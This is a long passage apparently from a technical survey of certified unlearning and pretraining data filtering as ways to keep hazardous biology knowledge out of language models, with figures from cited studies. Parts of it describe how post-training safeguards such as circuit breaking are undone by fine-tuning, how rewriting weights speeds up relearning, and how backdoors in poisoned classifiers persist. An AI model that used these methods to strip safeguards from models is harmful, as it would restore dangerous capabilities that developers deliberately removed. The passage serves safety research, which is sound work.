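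The guarantee becomes meaningless for a large forget set, because ε grows in proportion to the number of documents and δ grows even faster, reaching k·e^(kε)·δ for k documents. The biology forget corpus released with WMDP has 24,453 documents. Even at ε = 0.01 per document, which is far stricter than anyone achieves for a language model, ε for the whole corpus is about 245. That alone makes the guarantee empty, since it allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 10^106, and so does the δ for the whole corpus, which is above 1 for any realistic starting value.

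A developer who wants ε = 1 for the whole corpus needs an ε of about 0.00004 per document. The group rule gives a worst-case bound, and the corpus may well have influenced the model much less than the bound allows. But the developer would need evidence other than the certificate to show that.

### Noisy fine-tuning

Koloskova and colleagues apply noise after training instead, and only when someone asks for a removal. Their method fine-tunes the original model x̂ on the retain set for T steps:

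x₀ = clip(x̂, C₀)

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ(clip(gₜ, C₁) + λxₜ) + ξₜ₊₁

The weights form a long vector of numbers, which has a geometric length. The function clip(v, C) shortens v to length C if it is longer and otherwise leaves it unchanged. C₀ and C₁ are called clipping radii. The gradient gₜ comes from the retain set, γ is the step size, λ shrinks all the weights a little at each step, and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, added to every weight.

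To see why this gives a certificate, imagine running the procedure twice, once from the original model and once from a model trained without the forget set. The first clipping puts the two starting points at most 2C₀ apart. At each step the clipped gradients can push the runs apart by at most another 2γC₁, while the shrinking pulls them together and the noise blurs the remaining gap. None of this depends on the shape of the loss, so the method needs neither convexity nor smoothness. It does need the retain set. Without shrinking (λ = 0), the noise has to satisfy

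σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) · (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T)

The noise per step is lowest when the number of steps is T = C₀/(γC₁), which gives σ² = 36γC₀C₁ ln(1/δ)/ε². With C₀ = 20, C₁ = 10, γ = 0.01, ε = 1 and δ = 10^−5, T is 200 and σ is about 29. Output perturbation, a simpler method that adds all the noise at once, needs σ² = 8C₀² ln(1.25/δ)/ε², or a σ of about 194.

The smaller figure is a little misleading, since 200 independent additions of noise at 29 each combine to about 407. Spreading the noise over many steps doesn't reduce the total, but it lets the gradient steps repair some of the damage along the way. A second version of the method clips the whole model, instead of the gradient, at every step. It can work with about a dozen steps, but it needs more noise per step when γ is small.

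Koloskova and colleagues tested both versions on two small image classifiers, one with about 4,000 parameters for handwritten digits and one with about 20,000 for CIFAR-10. The forget set was a random 10% of the data, with ε = 1 and δ = 10^−5. After fewer than 100 noisy steps, they continued with ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set. On CIFAR-10, the number of passes through the data (epochs) needed to reach a given accuracy was:

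| Accuracy | Retraining | Output perturbation | Gradient clipping | Model clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

The saving is largest at accuracies too low to be useful in practice, and it shrinks as the target accuracy rises. With a network already trained on public images and only a small final section to unlearn, the method reached 60% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 categories, in 32 epochs, compared with 34 for retraining. DP-SGD never exceeded 20% within 50 epochs, even with ε relaxed to 50, which supports the group arithmetic.

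### More weights, more noise

In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) tried noisy fine-tuning on ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer that is still far larger than the networks in the original tests. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% as soon as unlearning began, and 300 further steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it.

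Much of this is due to the number of weights. Noise with standard deviation σ on each of d weights has a total length of about σ√d. One of the CIFAR-10 runs by Koloskova and colleagues used σ = 0.25 on 20,000 weights, which gives a length of about 35. They clipped the entire model to a length of 20, and each clipped gradient could move the weights by at most 0.1. For 7 billion weights, the same σ would give a length of about 21,000, though this is only an illustration because a larger model would need different clipping radii.

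The reported σ of 0.25 may be too low. For the settings reported with it (C₀ = 20, C₁ = 10, γ = 0.01, λ = 50), the simple formula in the same paper gives a σ of about 4. Koloskova and colleagues say they use a tighter, more complicated calculation in practice. However, Dolgova and Stich later derived a minimum noise level for this kind of proof, which is about 1.7 at the same settings. Either the reported settings are incomplete, or that run had a weaker certificate than ε = 1.

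High dimension doesn't always make certified unlearning impractical. In *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026), σ is proportional to how far the unlearned model might be from the exact optimum on the retain set. The expected error still grows with σ√d, but the developer can offset a large d by running the optimiser for longer, which brings the model closer to the optimum and so reduces σ. The extra work grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required, so even a very large d adds little work. This depends on having a single optimum, which the regularised problems in that paper have but neural networks don't.

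For neural networks, Dolgova and Stich divide the weights into k blocks and add noise to each block in turn while the others stay frozen. The blocks are perpendicular directions in the space of all weights, so they needn't match the network's layers. The blocks' ε values add up to the same total as before. The noise on each weight is no smaller, but each step disturbs only 1/k of the dimensions, so the length of the disturbance falls by a factor of √k. With ten blocks, it is about a third as long. To keep the disturbance at each step as short as in the 20,000-weight network, a 7-billion-weight model would need 350,000 blocks, each with its own series of noisy steps.

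### Can a certificate for any starting model save time?

The proof for noisy fine-tuning assumes nothing about the original model except that its weights have been clipped to length C₀, so it covers every starting model, including one with random weights. Dolgova and Stich argue that a method with a guarantee this broad cannot be both useful and much faster than retraining.

Suppose that noisy fine-tuning takes a trained model and, 95% of the time, produces one with at least 85% accuracy, in a tenth of the steps that the fastest possible retraining would need. If the same procedure starts from random weights instead, the certificate limits the probability of falling short of 85% to e^ε × 5% plus a negligible amount for δ. At ε = 0.1 that is about 5.5%. But training from random weights on the retain set is retraining, so the developer would have retrained the model ten times faster than the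 fastest possible method, which is a contradiction.

Dolgova and Stich present this result as a tension rather than a strict impossibility. Their argument assumes that reaching 85% accuracy with a 94.5% chance takes about as long as reaching it with a 95% chance, which they say is natural when ε and δ are small but need not always hold. The result also applies only when the number of steps is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on the starting weights, and it weakens as ε grows. At ε = 3, a 5% failure rate from the trained model is compatible with a 100% failure rate from random weights.

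Koloskova and colleagues' results look like a counterexample, since their method reached 40% accuracy in 10 epochs, while retraining took 18. In the run with σ = 0.25, accuracy dropped almost to zero during 30 noisy steps, then passed the retrained model's accuracy after about one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning. Koloskova and colleagues take this as a sign that the weights still held useful information from the original training.

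If the certificate is right, though, a random start should do nearly as well. The run's settings also suggest this. With γ = 0.01 and λ = 50, each step halves the weights, so after 30 steps the original model's direct contribution has shrunk to about a billionth. Some information could survive indirectly through the gradients, but it is hard to tell how much. More likely, the noisy steps leave the network at a better starting point than the standard random one, in which case the 18-epoch baseline was not the fastest way to retrain. Running the same 30 steps from random weights would show which explanation is right.

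Dolgova and Stich avoid the problem by no longer trying to cover every starting model. They replace the clipping radius with Δ(ρ), chosen so that the original model and its retrained counterpart are at most Δ(ρ) apart with probability at least 1 − ρ when both training runs use the same random seeds and data order. If the two models start close together, hiding the difference takes much less noise.

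Combining this change with block-wise noise greatly improves the results. After removing one whole class from CIFAR-10, the method reached 83.4% test accuracy in under a minute of computing, while retraining reached 86.1% in 46 minutes. When the forget set was a random 10% of the data, accuracy fell less and recovered further than with ordinary noisy fine-tuning given the same Δ(ρ).

The drawback is that the certificate now depends on a measurement. Dolgova and Stich estimated Δ(ρ) from ten pairs of training runs, and they say it needs measuring again if the kind of deletion changes substantially. Even if all ten pairs stay within some distance, they can't rule out a failure rate of 26%, far above a δ of 10^−5. The ten pairs would also take more than 15 hours if each run took as long as the retraining did. That may be worthwhile for a company that handles many similar requests on a small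 model, but for a single removal from a large language model, retraining once would take less computation.

If an estimate turns out too low, the developer can keep the same model and recalculate a larger ε for it without repeating the unlearning run. Researchers have proven limits on Δ(ρ) for convex losses and some shallow networks, but no general one for deep networks.

### Fitting the noise to the request

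Another way to reduce the noise is to set it for the example being removed instead of the worst-case one. Benarroch and colleagues calculate how far that example pushed the weights at each training step, which is the step size multiplied by the length of the example's gradient. They add up these pushes over all of training and set the noise in proportion to the total. The certificate applies only to that example and that dataset.

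They tested this on a model that estimates distances in photographs of rooms, built as a linear layer with 1,537 parameters on top of a frozen public network. The individual noise levels were lower, by a median factor of 11, than a single level high enough for all 38,400 training examples, and they were at most half as high for 98.9% of the examples. At ε = 0.1, the typical error after unlearning was between 0.8 and 3.0 metres for most of the examples they removed, compared with 4.5 metres with the single level.

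The gain may be smaller for hazardous knowledge. The examples that need the most noise are those that influenced the model most, and Guo and colleagues found that among handwritten digits these were the oddly shaped ones. Rare specialist papers might also have a strong influence. The method extends to groups of examples, but the proofs require a smooth convex loss when training has no added noise, and when it has added noise they cover only ridge regression, a simple linear method. Benarroch and colleagues say the main obstacle to extending the method further is the training of deep networks.

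### The largest certified language model

A non-exhaustive literature search in December 2026 found no language model of any size with a certificate for data removed after training. The largest model it found with a related guarantee is VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model that Google trained with DP-SGD from the start (*VaultGemma*, 2025). Developers can fine-tune larger models with differential privacy, but the guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data.

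VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. If models trained without one sequence passed a hazard test 2% of the time, models trained with it would pass at most about 15% of the time. But a paper of 8,000 tokens fills about eight sequences, which raises ε to 16 for the whole paper. The training mixture could also include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. For the whole WMDP biology corpus, ε would be about 49,000 even if each document filled only one sequence.

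The noise also made the model much weaker. VaultGemma scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size. Google's team judged it about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that, on average, 39.5% of VaultGemma's factual claims on science topics were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. Private training probably did not cause the whole gap, because VaultGemma also used the older Gemma 2 training recipe.

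The guarantee seems to work as Google intended. When the team prompted the model with the openings of about a million passages from its training data, it never continued one word for word or nearly so, whereas all the ordinary Gemma models sometimes did. But differential privacy limits only what a model can learn from any one sequence. By design, the model can still learn what many sequences have in common, which includes most of virology.

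## What a model that never saw the forget set can still know

A certificate limits an unlearned model's chance of passing a hazard test only relative to p, the reference model's chance. Its safety value therefore depends mainly on what a model can learn from the retained data.

### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that researchers have been using one word for two problems. Untraining removes the influence of the listed examples. They reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that those examples represent. Let F be the listed examples and F-full the set of all training examples that capture the concept (S and S-full in their notation). With D for the full training data, A for the training algorithm and U for the algorithm that alters the model, the two goals are:

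- Untraining: U(A(D), F, D) is indistinguishable from A(D∖F).
- Unlearning: U(A(D), F, D) is indistinguishable from A(D∖F-full).

Under this terminology, the standard definition of certified unlearning is untraining. The two goals coincide only if the developer has listed every example of the concept. With dangerous knowledge, the developer normally has only a sample and hopes the removal will generalise.

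Triantafillou and colleagues call their definition of unlearning a sketch, and note that an incomplete list of examples doesn't determine which concept is meant, which is a serious obstacle to certification. Ten papers on influenza are examples of influenza research, of virology and of medical writing, and F-full is different in each case. If one unlearned model were (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from the reference models for two of these concepts, the references would have to be (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ)-indistinguishable from each other. At ε = 0.1, if one reference passes a test 2% of the time, the other could pass it at most about 2.4% of the time. One model can't match two references that differ by more than this, so someone has to specify the concept before anyone can prove that it has been removed.

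Two measurements help to predict what untraining will do. The memorisation score, which Vitaly Feldman defined for classifiers in 2020, is the effect of an example on the model's prediction for that same example:

mem(i) = Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, f trained on D] − Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, f trained on D∖{i}]

Here f is the trained model, xᵢ is an input such as a photograph, and yᵢ is its label. A photograph of a cat that someone has labelled "chair" gets a high score, because a model would hardly ever call that cat a chair without having trained on that very example. An ordinary photograph of a cat scores close to zero. Cross-influence is the effect of example i on the prediction for a different example j:

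xinf(i, j) = Pr[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ, f trained on D] − Pr[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ, f trained on D∖{i}]

The subtracted term in the memorisation score is p for a test on example i alone. If the original model nearly always gets the example right and the score is high, retrained models usually get it wrong, so a certified unlearned model usually will too. If the score is near zero, retraining makes little difference to performance on the example, so a certified method can't make much difference either. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a forget set of two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still recognises the circles because many others remain in the data, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars remain.

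The extreme case is a model trained with differential privacy, which needs no change to untrain a single example. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, no example's memorisation score can exceed about 0.05. The model may still have learned the subject perfectly through generalisation, and unlearning the subject would then require a large change to the model.

Researchers often work on large language models whose training data they have never seen, and Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a forget set may therefore include text the model never trained on. If none of the text in the forget set F was in the training data D, then D∖F is just D, and the original model satisfies the definition of untraining with ε = δ = 0, whatever capabilities it has.

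The distinction also affects testing. Researchers commonly check that unlearning has worked by using membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a particular document was in the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues consider this test inappropriate for dangerous knowledge, because an attack can fail on every document in the forget set while the model retains knowledge of the subject from other documents.

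### One fact in 100 documents

Suppose 100 documents in the training data mention that the bridge in a small town opened in 1887. A developer wants the model to forget this date, finds 60 of the documents and puts them in the forget set. Models retrained without the forget set still see the date in the other 40 documents, and perhaps 95% of these models give the right year when asked. A perfect certificate, with ε = δ = 0, then guarantees that the unlearned model has a 95% chance of giving the right year. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^−5, the chance must be between about 94.5% and 95.5%.

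The developer would not have detected the problem from memorisation scores. Removing any one of the 100 documents leaves 99 others, so each document scores close to zero, even though the model learned the date only from these documents.

Now suppose the developer finds and removes all 100. Other documents still mention that the bridge opened in the same year as the town's railway station, and that the station opened in 1887. A model that combines these facts can still date the bridge. If 60% of retrained models do so, a certificate with ε = 0.1 guarantees that the unlearned model will do so at least 55.8% of the time.

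It isn't clear what F-full should contain here, because none of the remaining documents gives the bridge's date. The developer could break the inference by removing either the documents that link the bridge to the station or those that date the station, but a model should probably keep the station's date. Neither choice is obviously right, and a real scientific topic could involve a great many such inferences.

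Language models can make some inferences of this kind. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) asks whether a model could recover censored knowledge by piecing together hints scattered across its training documents, and tests simple versions of this. Models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could state whether the coin was biased. In another task, a model inferred that an unnamed city was Paris and used this to answer further questions. The models did this without worked examples in the prompt and without writing out any reasoning.

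These tasks are much easier than reconstructing a scientific method from the papers around it. A training set of only coin flips also gives a far stronger signal than a few hints in trillions of tokens of web text. But the models were from 2024, and the risk presumably grows as models get better at drawing inferences, so a forget set that was complete for one generation of models might not be complete for the next.

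### What happens when the list is incomplete

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct experiment on retrained language models, described in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token passages that each model had memorised, meaning it could produce the second half word for word from the first. When they deleted only exact copies of these passages from the training data and retrained from scratch, the new models could still complete up to 40% of them.

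Liu and colleagues searched the training data for text resembling a few randomly chosen surviving passages and found near-copies of every one, which explains how they survived. Many of the survivors were boilerplate, such as genealogy pages that probably differ little except in the surname. Others were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case in which a model had creatively reinvented a passage.

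A stricter filter worked much better. It deleted every 50-token stretch that shared any five consecutive tokens with a memorised passage, and the model could then recite only about 1% of the passages. But it also deleted about 31% of the training text, compared with 0.05% for the exact filter. This is promising for a developer who wants to stop a model from reciting particular passages and is willing to lose a lot of other text. It is less promising for removing facts, because a document can state the same fact without sharing any five-token sequence with the listed passages.

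An image classifier retrained without the harmful data its developer has identified can still learn the harmful behavior from examples the developer missed. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied developers who discover that someone has tampered with their training data but can identify only some of the altered examples. In one test, the researchers added a small white pattern to 500 photographs, 1% of the training set, and gave them all the same wrong label. A classifier trained on this data learns a backdoor, meaning that it assigns that label to any photograph with the pattern. Retraining without the identified photographs brought no improvement unless the developer had found at least 80% of the 500.

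Goel and colleagues found a different pattern when they swapped the labels on half of the photographs in two categories, such as cats and dogs. Retraining helped steadily more as the developer found more of the mislabelled examples. Dangerous knowledge could follow either pattern, depending on how many documents a model needs to learn it.

One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, shrinks the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the rest of the data. It removed the backdoor when the developer had identified only 10% of the altered photographs, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs by 8.9 percentage points and failed completely on the swapped labels. Goel and colleagues suggest that the backdoor depended on a few weights, whereas the confusion between categories was spread across many. Knowledge of a whole scientific field is probably spread across many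 weights too.

With 10% of the photographs identified, retrained models still have the backdoor, but the dampened model doesn't. If this happens reliably, it rules out a tight certificate, just as forgetting too much does. The developer then has to choose between matching the retrained model and removing the backdoor.

Goel and colleagues conclude that retraining stops being the gold standard once the list is incomplete. Besides removing data quickly, the developer then has to infer from a sample what else needs to go. Results in learning theory suggest that this may be impossible when the sample is small and the manipulation is hard to detect. Later work has kept this framing. Triantafillou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schoepf and colleagues that began to examine how the regularity of a corruption affects whether its removal generalises. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free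 Unlearning* (2026) describes the task as harder when a smaller share of the data to be removed has been identified.

Uncertified unlearning methods have a similar problem in language models. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, taught a model facts about invented authors, then used gradient ascent to remove only some of the facts about 20 of them. The average probability the model assigned to the correct answers fell from 0.995 to 0.312 for the targeted facts, but only to 0.624 for the other facts about the same 20 authors. It fell almost as far, to 0.658, for authors who weren't targeted at all, so the drop for the other facts was mostly general damage to the model.

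A retrained model would have kept the omitted facts, so by the standard of untraining, gradient ascent was right to leave them in place. Kim and colleagues count this as a failure because they aim to protect a person, whose request may leave out details that the model has memorised. They propose repeatedly prompting the model for information about the person and building the forget set from its answers. For dangerous knowledge, this would at least target information the model can produce, though it could easily miss information that the model contains but doesn't produce in response to those prompts.

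### Is a retrained model the wrong standard?

Alkhatib and colleagues go further and reject the retrained model as a standard. They argue that if a model that never trained on the offending data still produces harmful output, it has nothing to unlearn under the indistinguishability definition, but the people harmed are still entitled to a remedy.

The original classifier chose the right category for 84.1% of the forgotten photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A classifier retrained without those photographs chose the right category for 33.1% of them. Each classifier also produced prediction sets, which are lists of candidate categories calibrated to include the right one about 95% of the time. On the forgotten photographs, the retrained classifier's lists still included the right category at least 92% of the time, hardly less often than the original's.

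The accuracy figure is better evidence of remaining knowledge than the lists are. ImageNet classifiers normally choose among 1,000 categories, so guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time, far below 33.1%. A list can include the right answer just because it is long, and an uncertain classifier produces longer lists. Alkhatib and colleagues give no list lengths with these figures. If the retrained classifier's lists typically had three categories, it could still identify what the photographs show quite precisely, but only very roughly if they had 300.

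Their other examples come from CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on photographs with Creative Commons licences. When asked for SpongeBob SquarePants, it produces a recognisable picture of the character, and Bogen and colleagues also got a recognisable Mickey Mouse from it. But the licensed photographs include personal snapshots of such characters, for instance from Disney World, so these pictures don't show that a model can draw a character it has never seen. They are a good illustration of an incomplete forget set, because selecting images by licence left plenty of examples of the characters in the data.

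For hazardous capability, the objection holds whenever p is high or unknown. Matching a retrained model still has a use, because it is roughly what someone wants when they ask a company to erase their records.

### Observed data and latent information

Bogen and colleagues explain why deleting data may not remove a capability. They distinguish observed information, which appears in the training data as text or images, from latent information, which the model derives from patterns across many examples. A developer can find and delete observed information before training, and this is all that retraining directly targets. Retraining may also change what the model derives, but the relationship isn't understood well enough for anyone to guarantee the effect. For this reason, Bogen and colleagues put "gold standard" in quotation marks.

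One paper describes five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do. The most important for certificates is that removing training data doesn't guarantee that the corresponding outputs will disappear. A developer can delete every document that contains a particular phone number, but the model may still produce the number because it has learned what phone numbers look like.

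Enlarging the forget set helps, but the developer has to decide where to stop. For a model that shouldn't draw Spider-Man, deleting the official pictures leaves photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes at Halloween. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders, human figures and the colours red and blue would probably work, but the model would lose most of its usefulness. Bogen and colleagues list unintended consequences as a separate mismatch because both removing data and suppressing outputs tend to affect things nobody meant to change.

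Suppression is also no substitute for removal, because the information may still be in the weights and affect what the model does. A certificate avoids this particular problem. If the retrained model's weights contain no trace of a document, a tight certificate rules out a detectable trace in the unlearned model's weights.

Their other two mismatches are between a model and its outputs, and between those outputs and what people do with them. A model that never saw one patient's records might still infer the patient's state of health from a few details in the prompt and what it learned about similar people. An answer that is harmless by itself might supply the one step a knowledgeable user was missing. A certificate lets the unlearned model do either about as often as the retrained model would.

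Bogen and colleagues think that many of the safety problems come from latent information, meaning dangerous things that can be worked out from material that is innocuous or has important legitimate uses. Their example is a high school chemistry course, which contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules. They acknowledge that a formula is a long way from a usable weapon. Still, a forget set sure to prevent the derivation would have to include something like all of school chemistry, which few people would want removed from a general-purpose model.

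### Rare documents and general skills

The argument is much weaker when the danger lies in particular documents. Bogen and colleagues accept that developers may be able to remove some data that are harmful in themselves or very likely to be misused, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. Suppose a hazardous detail appears in only three documents and a model couldn't work it out from general knowledge, as with an experimental measurement. Models retrained without those documents might produce it one time in 1,000. With ε = 1 and δ = 10^−5, the unlearned model would produce it less than 0.3% of the time, even if the original model nearly always produced it.

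Research on memorisation supports this. Triantafillou and colleagues cite several studies in which unusual examples had the highest memorisation scores, and these are the examples for which retraining without them makes the most difference. A short list of documents to forget also makes the certificate easier to obtain, because ε under differential privacy grows with the number of documents on the list.

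The developer must also have found every copy, translation and paraphrase of the three documents, and the remaining data must not imply the detail some other way. A certificate is not evidence that either condition is met. Obscure material should have fewer copies to find, though Liu and colleagues' results show that searching for exact matches isn't enough.

Much of what would make a model useful to an attacker is closer to a skill, such as planning an experiment or working out why one failed, than to a missing measurement. Triantafillou and colleagues say that their definition applies only to concepts for which removing a well-defined part of the training data gives a meaningful reference model. They say edge detection, the ability to find the outlines of objects, may have no natural F-full because a model could learn it from many different images. Laboratory troubleshooting may be similar,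 since a model could learn it from papers and forum posts in every experimental science.

In such cases, a developer can still certify the removal of any chosen list of documents. That list also has a definite p, but its value cannot be determined from any proof about deletion. Estimating it requires training models without the documents and testing what they can do.

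## Models trained without the hazardous text: a measurement of the ideal case

Several research teams have removed sensitive documents from their training data and trained language models from scratch on the rest. Perfect unlearning gives the same distribution of models as retraining without the forget set, so these filtered models are roughly what unlearning with a perfect certificate (ε = δ = 0) would produce. They are therefore the best available evidence on p, the reference model's chance of passing a hazard test, and they show the most that a certificate can guarantee.

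### Where the comparison breaks down

A filtered model is a reference model only for the forget set that its filter removed. Filters miss some dangerous documents, so a filtered model may learn more than a model trained on none of them. Filters also delete a lot of harmless text, often on related subjects, so the model can learn less than it would have if the developer had removed only a short, precise list of documents.

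Researchers usually replace the text they delete, so that the filtered model trains on as many tokens as the unfiltered one. Under the standard definition of unlearning, the reference model trains only on the retain set. This difference probably matters little for hazardous knowledge, although replacement documents from neighbouring fields could teach some of it.

Training is also so expensive that most teams train one model per filter, which gives them a single draw from the full range of possible models that p describes.

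### The Deep Ignorance models

The largest of these experiments is *Deep Ignorance*, by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens were web text. The last 50 billion, used in a stage called annealing, were higher-quality text, almost a quarter of it from academic papers.

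Their filter has two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a blocklist of 6,178 specialist terms, which a language model extracted from the papers in the WMDP biology corpus. The second runs a small classifier on the flagged documents to select which to delete. Applying both stages to all the data added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The strong filter skips the classifier and deletes everything the blocklist flags, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter handles the pretraining documents the same way but uses the classifier on the annealing documents, deleting 4.96% of them.

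On a varied set of labelled documents, the blocklist caught 98% of those with biothreat-related content, but only 44% of the documents it flagged had any such content. The team did not measure the blocklist's accuracy on the training data because labelling enough documents would have been very difficult. They looked at a few deleted documents and found a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmers' discussion of how to disguise code.

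| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All WMDP biology questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Questions that are hard to guess from the options | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Answers scored without showing the options | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

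Guessing scores 25% on each of the three biology tests. In the third, the model never sees the four options together. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer and count the most probable one as its choice. Both filtered models scored at about chance on this test, so whatever the filters missed did not teach them the material in a form the test could detect.

On the harder multiple-choice questions, filtering removed only about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance. The remaining advantage may come partly from general biology knowledge and partly from skill at multiple-choice tests. Always picking the longest option scores 46% on the full set of questions, better than either filtered model. To check whether the filtered models were merely unfamiliar with the format, the team trained the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model on almost 100,000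 other multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points, so the gap between them is probably a real difference in knowledge.

General ability hardly changed. But the models were weak, because the team trained the unfiltered one only until it passed 50% on WMDP biology and spent the rest of its computing budget on the filtered ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size trained on far more text, scores 72% on the same questions.

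For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard, to the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking fine-tunes the model so that hazardous text produces internal signals unrelated to the ones it produced before. It did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the options were hidden.

### Resistance to fine-tuning

Circuit breaking did much worse when the team fine-tuned the models. In the longest tests, they trained each model on the WMDP biology papers for 10,000 steps (305 million tokens). The filtered models outlasted the post-training safeguards by more than a factor of ten. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. We would expect this if circuit breaking had suppressed the knowledge, while the filtered models had never acquired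 it.

The team concedes that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Each run took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone who can manage a hundred steps can probably manage thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing power, particularly for truly dangerous material, but how much an attacker would need is unknown.

They also added AI-written documents full of false biology to the annealing data, hoping to make the right answers harder to learn. This slowed relearning slightly on multiple-choice questions, but on the other tests it was more likely to raise the filtered model's scores than to lower them.

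In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that filtering made these models resistant at all. They fine-tuned the strong-filter and unfiltered models on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps, then tested them on held-out questions. The filtered model scored 45.3% and the unfiltered model 60.0%, which appears to support the original finding.

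They then rewrote the filtered model's weights in a mathematically equivalent form. The rewritten model gives the same answers, but the same training procedure changes it faster. It scored 69.3% on the questions it was trained on, up from 58.5% without the rewriting and about the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%. Rewriting the unfiltered model in the opposite way made it learn more slowly than the original filtered model. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance of its own.

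That conclusion goes further than the results. On the held-back questions, which are a better test of knowledge, the rewritten model reached 54.0%, so rewriting closed more than half of the gap but not all of it. The comparison is also between a sped-up filtered model and an unmodified unfiltered model, though an attacker could presumably speed up both. There were only three runs of each kind, and their scores varied by several points. All the runs used plain gradient descent, and other training algorithms may respond differently to rewriting.

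Their theoretical point is stronger. A model trained without a dataset contains no information about that particular dataset, but it could still learn the same material quickly. They construct a simple model that contains no information about the right answers and still learns them in a single training step. Even a perfect certificate therefore cannot guarantee slow relearning without a further assumption about how the model responds to training.

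### Information supplied in the prompt

A model that lacks a piece of knowledge can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that this limits every form of unlearning, including exact retraining. They divide knowledge into axioms, which are basic facts, and theorems, which are concepts built from those facts. In their example, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops.

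Suppose a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger from a model. The model still has the concepts "big", "striped" and "cat", which the developer can't remove without making it worse on zebras and other permitted subjects. If a user defines a tiger in the prompt, the model can reason about tigers. The same is true of a model that was never trained on the concept, and no unlearning method can remove a concept more thoroughly than that.

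The paper makes a conceptual argument and has no experiments, but *Deep Ignorance* reports a relevant one. The team took 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP biology papers and had an AI model write a multiple-choice question about each. They asked the questions "closed-book", with no extra material, and "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well on the open-book questions. Models with circuit breaking did badly even with the answer in the prompt, and adding circuit breaking to a filtered model gave it the same protection. But when the team combined fine-tuning with open-book questions, every defence failed.

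The limitation applies equally to certified models. Prompting is part of the procedure applied to a released model, so under a tight certificate the unlearned model will use information supplied in a prompt about as well as the reference model does. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. Developers can do this only while the weights stay on their machines.

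*Deep Ignorance* replies that someone who can find the right document could simply read it, so the model may add little. This is a good argument for questions like the paper's, where the abstract contains the answer. It is less convincing for an attacker who can find the papers but can't understand them, or who needs help applying them to a problem that none of them describes. A company with a hosted model could use the same property to give vetted researchers a filtered model with a restricted database, and everyone else the model alone.

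### Filtering individual words

Deleting whole documents is an imprecise way to remove a subject from training data, because an otherwise unrelated page can contain a sentence or two about it. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from stray phrases in English web pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the subject closest to it. A classifier identified the medical tokens in each document. In the most thorough version, the researchers replaced those tokens with a blank marker and did not train the model to predict them.

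The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The largest model trained with this method predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one 30th. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but did not get noticeably worse at subjects outside biology and medicine. When asked open-ended health questions, one model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

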